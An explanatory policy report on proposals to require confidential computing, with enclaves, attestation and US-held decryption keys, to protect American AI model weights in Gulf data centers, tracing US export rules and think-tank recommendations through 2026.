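# Proposals to require confidential computing in Gulf and other foreign AI compute deals

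## What is confidential computing, and why apply it to AI models hosted abroad?

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. It is meant to keep that data secret even from the company that owns and runs the computer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer versions of it to their cloud customers.

Some American analysts and officials also want to use confidential computing to protect American AI models that run in foreign data centers. The Gulf is the main case. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build such centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Under the scheme, an American company would encrypt its model before sending it abroad. A machine there could decrypt the model only inside a sealed-off part of its chips,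 and only with a key that someone in the United States had agreed to send.

### Why one copy is enough

The core of an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. Using the finished weights to answer requests is called inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

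A copy of an AI model's weights is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model, according to Jang (2025) in *American AI Exports Program Comments*, a submission to the US Commerce Department. Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would need only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, and computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief could then run the model without monitoring or restrictions, and the developer could not recall the copy.

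The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which gives some protection against theft over a network, because the transfer takes time and may be noticed. But RAND warned that a version compressed to four bits per weight can still perform decently, and that for some designs even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. Size also does little to stop someone who can carry the disks out of the building.

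When a customer in Abu Dhabi uses a model hosted in Virginia, only questions and answers cross the border, and the weights stay in Virginia. If the model is hosted in Abu Dhabi, the weights have to be there too. Inference multiplies the user's input by the weights of each layer in turn, so the machines need the weights of every layer unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers that remain encrypted, but it is not yet practical at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Each foreign site that serves the model on its own therefore holds a full copy and has to decrypt it. As Jang points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the developer's overall security is then only as strong as that of its weakest site.

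### Enclaves, attestation and key release

Data can be at rest in storage, in transit across a network, or in use, which means it is in a computer's memory during processing. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Data in use is exposed because an ordinary server has to decrypt a file before working on it, and whoever controls the server can then read its memory. Criminals have done this for years, and the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, gives the breach of the retailer Target as an example.

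An enclave, or trusted execution environment, closes that gap with hardware. It is an isolated part of one or more processors, and nothing outside it can read its data or change its data or code. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), outsiders include the machine's operating system, its administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access.

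Attestation lets a model's owner in California check whether a machine in the Gulf has an enclave. Without that check, isolation is of little use to the owner. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing it with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The owner, or a server acting for the owner, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

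The model's weights are encrypted in transit and in storage, and the decryption key is kept on a separate server. That server releases the key only after the enclave's attestation passes verification, and encrypts it so that only the attested enclave can decrypt it.

### Why an enclave on the main processor does not cover a model

Enclaves on central processors (CPUs) are well established. Jang dates ARM's version to 2004, Intel's to 2015 and AMD's to 2017. When an AI model runs, however, the CPU coordinates the work while graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computation and keep the model's weights in their own memory. If the enclave covers only the CPU, an attacker who can read GPU memory can take the weights.

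Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of extending the protection to GPUs. A GPU can have its own enclave, receiving encrypted weights and decrypting them internally. Or engineers can attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's enclave, though they acknowledge that this is "not airtight" because traffic between the two chips is unencrypted. The first option is better, but it became generally available only in 2024, with Nvidia's H100 the first GPU to offer it.

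A GPU with its own enclave still depends on the CPU. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on a CPU enclave to isolate GPU memory and check code. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's enclave can therefore expose a model running on Nvidia's chips. For this reason, Nvidia's attestation service checks evidence from both processors before anyone releases a key.

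### Four possible thieves

How much confidential computing matters depends on who is trying to steal the weights. Four kinds of attacker need to be considered separately, because ordinary security addresses two of them but largely relies on the other two acting in good faith.

An outside hacker has no legitimate access and works over the network. The standard defenses are prompt software updates, strong authentication, encrypted storage, and monitoring. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these work at AI companies. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that most of these companies have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023.

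A rogue employee at the AI company or the data center already has a password or a badge. Companies respond by giving fewer people access, requiring two people to approve sensitive changes, vetting staff, and letting them use the model's weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminal hackers, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It also covers state programs, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic leaves theft by a determined state to a higher standard that it expects to need later.

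The host operator is the company that runs the data center. It employs the guards, holds the door keys and controls the administrator accounts, so most of the measures above depend on its good faith. RAND's most basic level of protection relies on the cloud provider's own guards for physical security. A contract can set penalties for misconduct, and an audit may detect it afterwards, but neither prevents the operator from reading the memory of a machine it controls. Engineers designed confidential computing for this case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage. Where an American cloud firm runs the foreign site, the operator is a smaller worry, though local staff still work in the building.

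A host state can order the operator to give it access, seize machines and keep them for as long as it likes, and compel local staff to help. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, but most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND warned that companies will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power for such operations on their own soil.

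It is unclear whether enclaves can protect a model from the state that hosts it. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks by a machine's owner uneconomical, but acknowledges that nation states may weigh the costs differently. It considers simple physical attacks in scope, such as plugging a hostile device into a port, but excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as putting probes on the chip. A government that impounded a server would have that access, and researchers have already broken some current enclaves with physical attacks.

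### RAND's security levels

Much of the policy discussion uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, which grades security by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. From the third level up, the report also recommends independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No number set |
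| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | No number set |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers | Four |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Eight |

Confidential computing enters at SL4, and SL5 includes everything in SL4. RAND had interviewed about thirty experts, who disagreed about much of what the top two levels require but agreed overwhelmingly on this measure. The recommendation came with three conditions:

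- The enclave must include protection against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and stay there.
- The enclave must run only signed code that auditors have examined in advance, and that code may output nothing except the model's responses.

RAND added that GPU enclaves did not yet meet the condition on physical attack, and that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Almost two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial vendors still leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. The Gulf proposals would keep control of the keys in the United States, which is in tension with the condition on keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read that condition as effectively requiring the key-management system to run inside the enclave.

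Discussions of the idea usually start with RAND, but RAND was writing for AI companies that wanted to secure their own systems, and it put government measures outside its scope. Proposals to make its advice a condition on exports came later. In May 2024, as Jang records, OpenAI also called for weights that only authorized GPUs could decrypt, and Google DeepMind listed chips with confidential computing among the measures for its most capable future models.

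*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no AI company then met even SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since extended the framework to research know-how, which an enclave around the weights cannot protect because it resides in documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more relevant here. It presents a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that rely on strict partitioning and one-way data links. In 2024 RAND held that SL5 was not yet achievable. It now considers that builders could construct these facilities with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are quite different uses from those of a commercial data center in the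 Gulf with many customers.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People arguing about AI chips abroad often conflate three worries: that the chips will be smuggled, that they will be misused on site, and that the models on them will be stolen.

Smuggled chips are approved for one country but end up with a buyer whom US rules exclude, typically in China. The direct technical remedy is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. An enclave does not prevent smuggling, because a smuggled GPU will still run whatever model its new owner loads. However, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect that attestation, which confidential computing also uses, could help show that chips have stayed in place and done only the work their owners declared.

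Chips can be misused without being moved. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists both smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware as ways for Chinese developers to get around export controls. The usual safeguards against misuse are checks on customers and limits on what they may run. Enclaves can make these safeguards harder to apply, because they hide a tenant's work from the operator, who might otherwise notice a problem. Attestation can identify the software, but Petrie and colleagues point out that hardware cannot determine what people do with the results. For example, a chip cannot distinguish a user searching for flaws in a computer system to repair them from one who means to exploit them.

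Confidential computing is suited to preventing the theft of model weights. Petrie and colleagues describe models that run only on approved devices, so that a developer could deploy them in less trusted countries without anyone there being able to extract them. Even then, a rival could use distillation, which means sending a model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The answers have to leave the enclave for the service to be useful, so whoever monitors the customers' accounts has to stop distillation.

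## What security conditions has the United States set on Gulf AI data centers?

The US government has never publicly required confidential computing in a Gulf data center. It came closest with the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set detailed security standards for foreign sites that stored the weights of advanced American models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before anyone had to meet those standards. Washington has instead controlled the Gulf's AI data centers through individual export licenses, whose conditions it has not published. Since July 2026, the UAE government, the country's leading AI company and eight American technology companies have been able to receive AI chips in the UAE without a license.

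### Licenses and promises before 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those restrictions and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS presented the changes as a way to close loopholes.

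US export rules sort countries into lettered groups, which can overlap. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The new requirement covered D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4 in 2023, so shipments of the most advanced AI chips to either country needed BIS's permission.

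A license requirement lets BIS refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, but it does not specify what those conditions will be. The 2023 rule controlled where chips could go but set no standard for protecting the models that would run on them.

The first known security terms for a particular Gulf company came from a commercial deal. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding agreement that gave both governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. American officials had worried about G42's links with Chinese suppliers, and press reports at the time said that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The agreement's text is not public, but Smith told Reuters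 in May 2024 that G42 would have to identify who was using Microsoft's technology, and that Microsoft could seek penalties through arbitration in London.

In the same interview, Smith said a later phase of the deal might send model weights to the UAE. Confidential computing is meant to keep weights encrypted during use, but he thought a way to do this was at least a year off. Nvidia's first GPU enclaves were only just reaching the market. Microsoft was therefore considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with its own entry restrictions. It hoped to encrypt weights during use later, and neither government is known to have demanded this.

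BIS opened another route that autumn, when its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the validated end user (VEU) program to data centers. A VEU is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so its suppliers do not need a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS details of their customers and their "technology security guardrails". The host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". This was the first published rule to address the host state's behavior, but it relied on the host state's word, and an enclave is supposed to make that kind of trust less necessary.

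### What the Diffusion Rule required of sites that held weights

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, was the first US export control on model weights. It created a category of controlled goods, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending these weights abroad would require a license unless an exception applied. The rule also limited where companies could place their computing power.

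One exception relevant to the Gulf let companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries store controlled weights in most of the world without a license. The storage site had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, guidelines BIS had written for VEU data centers, even if the site was outside the VEU program.

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was on the list of allies, so G42 would have needed a license to hold a frontier model's weights, while Microsoft could have kept the same weights in its own Abu Dhabi data center under the exception. The rule addressed the risk of an untrustworthy operator by limiting which operators could hold weights without a license, whereas confidential computing is meant to make the choice of operator matter less.

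The most specific protections for weights were in paragraph 15. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation as it stood in August 2026, lists three:

- The operator had to keep the weights on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations".
- For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out the "output rate of information necessary for its legitimate functionality". It then had to monitor the rate and prevent the interface from exceeding it.
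- If that rate would allow someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to give access "only through a narrow, well-defined API", for example one that handled inference requests.

An API lets one program send requests to another. A narrow API offers only a few operations, such as answering a question, so a customer can use the model but has no command for copying files. The operator also had to review the API and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

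The six-month test would have required most commercial inference on a large model to go through a narrow API. If the weights fill one terabyte, a connection that sends out 63 kilobytes a second could transmit the whole file in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. A service answering a few hundred users at once can exceed that rate with ordinary text.

Paragraph 14 required operators to meet the requirements associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and to have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Paragraph 18 required operators to vet everyone who could enter unescorted, exclude people who had worked for the government, military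 or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, and run a program to detect insider threats.

To counter smuggling, the supplement also required VEUs to report the number of chips at each facility twice a year and to agree on a secure shipping plan with the chip supplier.

Supplement No. 10 does not mention confidential computing, enclaves or remote attestation by hardware. The word "attested" refers to the outside assessor's yearly certificate. The closest provision requires "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". An operator could have offered enclaves to meet this requirement, but could also have met it without them.

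Paragraph 15 resembles RAND's condition that code in an enclave may output only the model's responses. But an API restricts only the people who use it, and an administrator who controls the server can bypass it.

The standards therefore covered outside hackers and rogue employees thoroughly but did much less to protect against the host state. Paragraph 14 required "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but a company's procedures cannot stop a government from taking the chips by force. For VEUs approved for a single country, Washington also needed an arrangement with that country's government. If either side ended the arrangement, the operator could lose its VEU status, which would stop further chip shipments but would not recover weights already copied.

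### Why none of those standards applies today

BIS (2025) gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, and until January 15, 2026 for its three paragraphs on security. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. According to the risk analysis firm Kharon, BIS said it would publish a formal rescission later and had told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

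The formal rescission took another 18 months, and the text stayed in the regulations until then. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the rescission was legally a rule.

BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which records that BIS never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that category 4E091 is gone. The two parts of the Diffusion Rule that survive are a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, neither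 of which protects model weights.

Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, adds that BIS removed the data center VEU framework from the regulations. Even if some of Supplement No. 10 remains, its restrictions on where companies may store model weights and how people may access them no longer have any effect, because they covered only weights in category 4E091.

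### The deals and licenses of 2025

Commerce announced the rescission on the eve of President Trump's visit to the Gulf. During that trip, American technology companies announced deals with Saudi, Emirati and Qatari partners. The United States and the UAE also signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The White House said that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology, and would invest in American data centers at least as large as those it built at home. The terms the White House described did not include protection for model weights.

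Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and that Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, had spoken of 600,000 over three years. But the 2023 license requirement remained after the Diffusion Rule ended, and approvals came slowly. Microsoft says it received licenses in September 2025 for its own data centers in the UAE. G42 and Humain had to wait until November, when the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for each company, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country.

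Commerce made these approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It has named the two companies and the maximum number of chips but has not published the requirements. The export control statute allows it to keep licensing information confidential.

One condition is known indirectly. Just Security points out that the licenses for the UAE limited China's ability to use data centers there remotely. The public also knows something about the bargaining, since Commerce reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges. Several matters that bear on the protection of weights remain unknown:

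- whether the conditions covered model weights at all, or only the chips
- whether they required enclaves, attestation or any other measure in hardware
- whether American officials or outside auditors could inspect the sites
- what penalty would follow a breach

The licenses probably did not require confidential computing. Officials' public concerns were about G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei and the UAE's wider relationship with China. Conditions addressing those concerns would cover customers, suppliers and the location of chips. This is an inference from officials' public statements, and the license texts could prove it wrong.

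Deliveries were modest at first. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

In March 2026 the press reported on a draft Commerce rule that would have tied large chip purchases to investment in the United States or to security guarantees from the buyer's government. The rule would have made the kind of bargain struck with the UAE a general policy, and officials might have used the security guarantees to require enclaves. The draft did not become a general rule. In July BIS was still enforcing the older license requirement for selected groups of countries, and the summary of its November rule includes no exchange of chips for investment or guarantees. The UAE's own bargain continued separately. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE reaffirmed its promise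 to match its data centers at home with investments in American ones.

### The UAE's new status since July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group with the most favorable treatment. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support for American operations against Iran, and its commitment to prevent the diversion of technology.

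Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that companies including G42, Amazon and xAI no longer needed licenses for AI chips. Some other coverage went further and described such hardware as license-free for the UAE as a whole, which Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) sought to correct. BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips and made exceptions for recipients on an approved list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise stresses that access depends on approval. The list appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

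| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a license for AI chips? | Limits and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud business | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | Includes their subsidiaries; no expiry date |
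| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies | Yes | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The exception applies only if the final recipient and all the end users of a shipment are on the list. When a company asks to join the list, the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule sets no security standard for applicants' data centers and no conditions on model weights, and it does not mention enclaves or attestation.

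The change was much larger for G42 than the law firms' cautions might suggest. Just Security concludes that G42 can now buy chips and host frontier models without the security conditions that Commerce had placed on earlier shipments. Under a general provision of the export regulations, § 750.7(i), license conditions stop binding exporters and foreign recipients once the same goods no longer need a license, so BIS did not have to cancel the November 2025 requirements one by one. The change therefore also appears to release G42 from conditions on chips it had already received.

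The restrictions in Part 744 of the regulations still apply after approval. They forbid certain uses and users, such as weapons programs and companies on US blacklists. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to prevent smuggling, but neither measure protects the weights of a model running in Abu Dhabi.

G42's approval is also temporary. The rule gives G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027 to become US companies, and if they don't, they will have to apply to keep their status. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which Just Security expects would give Washington more oversight of the company. But G42's machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE government could reach them, so the change in ownership would do more to reduce the risk from G42 as operator than the risk from the UAE government.

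The United States gave up considerable leverage for little visible security benefit. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return, and it warns that protecting model weights from theft may become harder because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there. BIS cites the UAE's commitment to prevent the "diversion and misuse" of sensitive technology, but it published no measure that outsiders could use to check that commitment. Diversion also mainly concerns chips changing hands, rather than the theft of weights.

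Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment. It remains in Country Group D:4, so exports of advanced AI chips to Humain still need licenses, and BIS can set new conditions with each one. The unpublished conditions of November 2025 still apply to the chips that Humain bought under them. Two Gulf companies that received the same number of chips on similar terms are therefore now under different rules. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the UAE's status, and doubts that the United States can keep favoring one partner for long.

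### New limits on Chinese customers

BIS restored one kind of control over UAE data centers in November 2026, in the rule that formally ended the Diffusion Rule. For years, export controls had mostly not covered renting out computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 official opinion that cloud computing services were not subject to the export regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore often rent one in another country.

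Under the new rule, exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the total can be spread over several data centers if they are linked. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt.

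The control applies wherever the data center is. It falls under Part 744, whose restrictions still apply to companies on the UAE's approved list, so G42 can buy chips without a license but needs one before it rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. This restores some of the protection that Just Security had said was lost in July. However, BIS will consider applications case by case, and the control does not cover Chinese customers below the threshold. Data centers that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain a license.

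To comply, data centers have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. These checks can keep a Chinese developer from renting the machines, but they do not protect an American model from the data center's operator. The rule's summary does not mention enclaves. The same rule abolished category 4E091, so the export regulations no longer have a specific category for a frontier model's weights, wherever the model runs.

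### Attacks on the data centers

Data centers in the Gulf were also among Iran's first targets in the war of 2026. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the country's largest AI campus. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles had hit the company's sites in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed. Encryption cannot prevent such outages, though it can keep the model weights on a damaged server secret.

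## What do the published proposals ask for?

None of the main published proposals would require enclaves, or decryption keys held in the United States, as a condition of exporting AI chips to the Gulf. The closest is a December 2025 comment to the Commerce Department from Elsie Jang, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Jang asked officials to treat GPU enclaves as one factor in deciding which AI exports to support. Most other analysts ask for audits, customer checks and ways to track chips. Some also recommend confidential computing, but mainly to protect the host country's data from American companies.

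The compulsory scheme therefore combines ideas from several sources. RAND and the AI companies worked out the technical parts so that companies could protect their own models, and Jang applied them to exports. Other analysts, mostly worried about China getting chips, argued that Washington should use its control over the chip supply to impose security terms.

### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The order directed the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell complete AI systems abroad, from chips and data centers to models and applications. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, the program offers these groups federal financing, faster export licensing and diplomatic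 support.

Each group must name its target countries and explain who will build and own the system, according to JD Supra's *US Department of Commerce issues milestone RFI for the American AI Export Program*. The Secretary of Commerce evaluates the proposals. *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says the Secretary must consult the secretaries of State, War and Energy and the director of the White House science office.

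The order also requires every proposal to include "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems". Enclaves would meet this requirement, but so would guards and strong passwords. On October 28, 2025, the Department of Commerce (2025) asked the public for advice on running the program, including its national security rules. Jang, IFP and the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal replied.

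The program is voluntary, so any security requirement in it would bind only the companies that want its help. G42 and eight American technology companies gain nothing from faster licensing in the UAE, because they have not needed licenses for AI chips there since July 2026. IFP also advised Commerce not to spend the program's money on the Gulf, where large investments were already under way, and to favor contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. Even if Jang's proposal succeeded in full, it could therefore have little effect on the data centers in Abu Dhabi.

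### GPU enclaves as one factor among several

Jang is concerned with the theft of weights by a foreign data center's operator or host government. The comment makes three recommendations:

- Commerce should consider whether the GPUs or other AI chips in an export package support confidential computing.
- Commerce should recognize that this technology protects against local operators and foreign governments.
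- Commerce should consider supporting technical standards for it, perhaps by updating existing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A factor is much weaker than a condition, because Commerce could still approve a package without enclaves if it liked the rest of the offer. Jang's test is also easy to pass, because the hardware only has to support confidential computing. An operator could leave the feature switched off and still pass. IFP describes the feature as already widely available on modern AI chips, so almost any package built around Nvidia's current GPUs would qualify.

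Jang's comment also proposes that officials look at how well a manufacturer has secured the feature, for example through outside audits, attacks staged by independent testers, and rewards for people who report flaws. This would do more to separate strong packages from weak ones, because a manufacturer could not pass just by listing enclaves among a chip's features.

Jang acknowledges that confidential computing is still maturing and recommends it for the highest-risk deployments. On the H100, it does not yet support large-scale training at full performance, though Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do better. This limitation matters less for the Gulf scheme, which would use enclaves mainly for inference.

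The claim about foreign governments is harder to defend. Jang told Commerce that enclaves can protect weights even when local operators or state actors have physical access to the machines. That is a stronger claim about physical attacks than either the Confidential Computing Consortium or RAND made. Commerce could more easily defend the claim that enclaves make it harder to steal weights this way.

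The recommendation on standards deserves more attention than it has received. NIST's reports on hardware security date from 2022 and 2023, before GPU enclaves were generally available, and cover only CPUs. According to Jang, no international standard covers enclaves in AI chips, and a Chinese standard that took effect in August 2025 doesn't cover them either. Without a standard, officials could require "confidential computing" in a license, but an exporter and an auditor might disagree about what meets the requirement.

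### Audits, customer checks and chip tracking

The proposals written for the Gulf deals mostly address a different danger, which is that China will obtain the chips or use them remotely. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, set out an early list for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace while Trump was still in Abu Dhabi. They wanted the deals to include measures such as these:

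- Companies that receive large numbers of chips should cut ownership and financial ties to China, Russia and other US adversaries, and remove equipment that came from those countries.
- Large data centers that develop or run advanced models should follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely. They should also meet a standard equivalent to the one for federal contractors that handle unclassified data.
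- Chinese customers should not be able to use the chips remotely to train advanced models, or for military or intelligence work.
- Recipients should need permission from Washington before they re-export the chips or transfer them to anyone else.
- Recipients should report regularly on where the chips are and how they protect them.

Only the standard for data centers directly addresses the theft of weights, and it relies on the operator to implement it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also want legal guarantees from the host government and ways to verify them. They suggest that American companies should own all or part of the largest projects, so that US officials would have authority over a company involved if something went wrong.

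Their main means of enforcement is the threat to refuse future export licenses. AI chips last only three to five years, so a Gulf company that broke the rules would eventually run out of usable hardware. That makes the threat a sensible way to police the use of chips, but it works less well for model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once and could then run the model for years on chips already installed. The threat also became much weaker in the UAE when BIS lifted the license requirement for G42, though BIS could still let G42's approval lapse in April 2027.

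*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a CNAS report, gives more attention to intellectual property. Egan, a former Australian government official, wants any deal with the UAE to include strong cybersecurity and physical security for the sensitive AI intellectual property stored in its data centers. Egan also wants the UAE to check who is using the machines and prevent chips from reaching China. The report suggests starting from the security requirements in the Diffusion Rule, which the US government had just abandoned. They would have restricted how model weights could leave a site, but they did not mention enclaves.

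For Saudi Arabia, Egan leaves the safeguards to further negotiation. The report also covers India, Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom, recommending different terms for each. Brazil, for example, would have to prevent China from remotely using large amounts of computing power there, and could receive help with agricultural AI in return.

Egan favors putting some controls into hardware, mainly to check where chips are. The report recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund development of these features, because they need more testing before manufacturers build them into commercial chips. It also suggests that the State Department explore offering larger exports to countries that accept technical safeguards. Washington could make the same offer to countries that accept enclaves, though Egan does not propose this.

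IFP's list is the most detailed of the think tanks' proposals and is modeled on the program under which BIS approved data centers in advance. An export package that gave a foreign country direct access to large amounts of computing power would include a security plan covering staff, buildings and networks. The companies would certify what the chips were for, keep them at the approved site, maintain records, and report changes of ownership. BIS could inspect the site and ask for the records at any time.

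For high-risk destinations, such as known smuggling hubs or countries that have used technology for surveillance and other abuses, IFP suggests adding stricter federal security standards and location verification on the chips. It would place almost no restrictions on small exports. IFP says the measures should protect model weights as well as chips, but its list contains no measure specifically for weights. It suggests that BIS could encourage companies to comply by processing their license applications faster.

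IFP would also rather have American companies run the foreign data centers than sell chips to local companies. An American operator can check its customers, keep records of use and withdraw access, whereas a seller loses that control once the chips leave the country. This reduces the risk from the operator without new technology, but it does less to reduce the risk from the host state, which could still enter the building.

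Some academics also recommend storing weights in encrypted form at Gulf sites, which would not protect them while the model is running.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* lists theft of American intellectual property among the risks, but the conditions it recommends concern the Gulf's relations with China rather than the mechanics of protecting a model. Washington could, for example, ask Gulf governments to limit their investments in Chinese AI companies and replace Chinese cloud services. The Abu Dhabi government's online services platform, TAMM, ran on Tencent's cloud at the time.

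The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) asked the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements it had set for G42 and Humain. Its main argument was commercial, since companies planning data centers need to know the rules in advance. Publication would also help anyone who wanted to strengthen the requirements, because outsiders cannot identify gaps in requirements they haven't seen.

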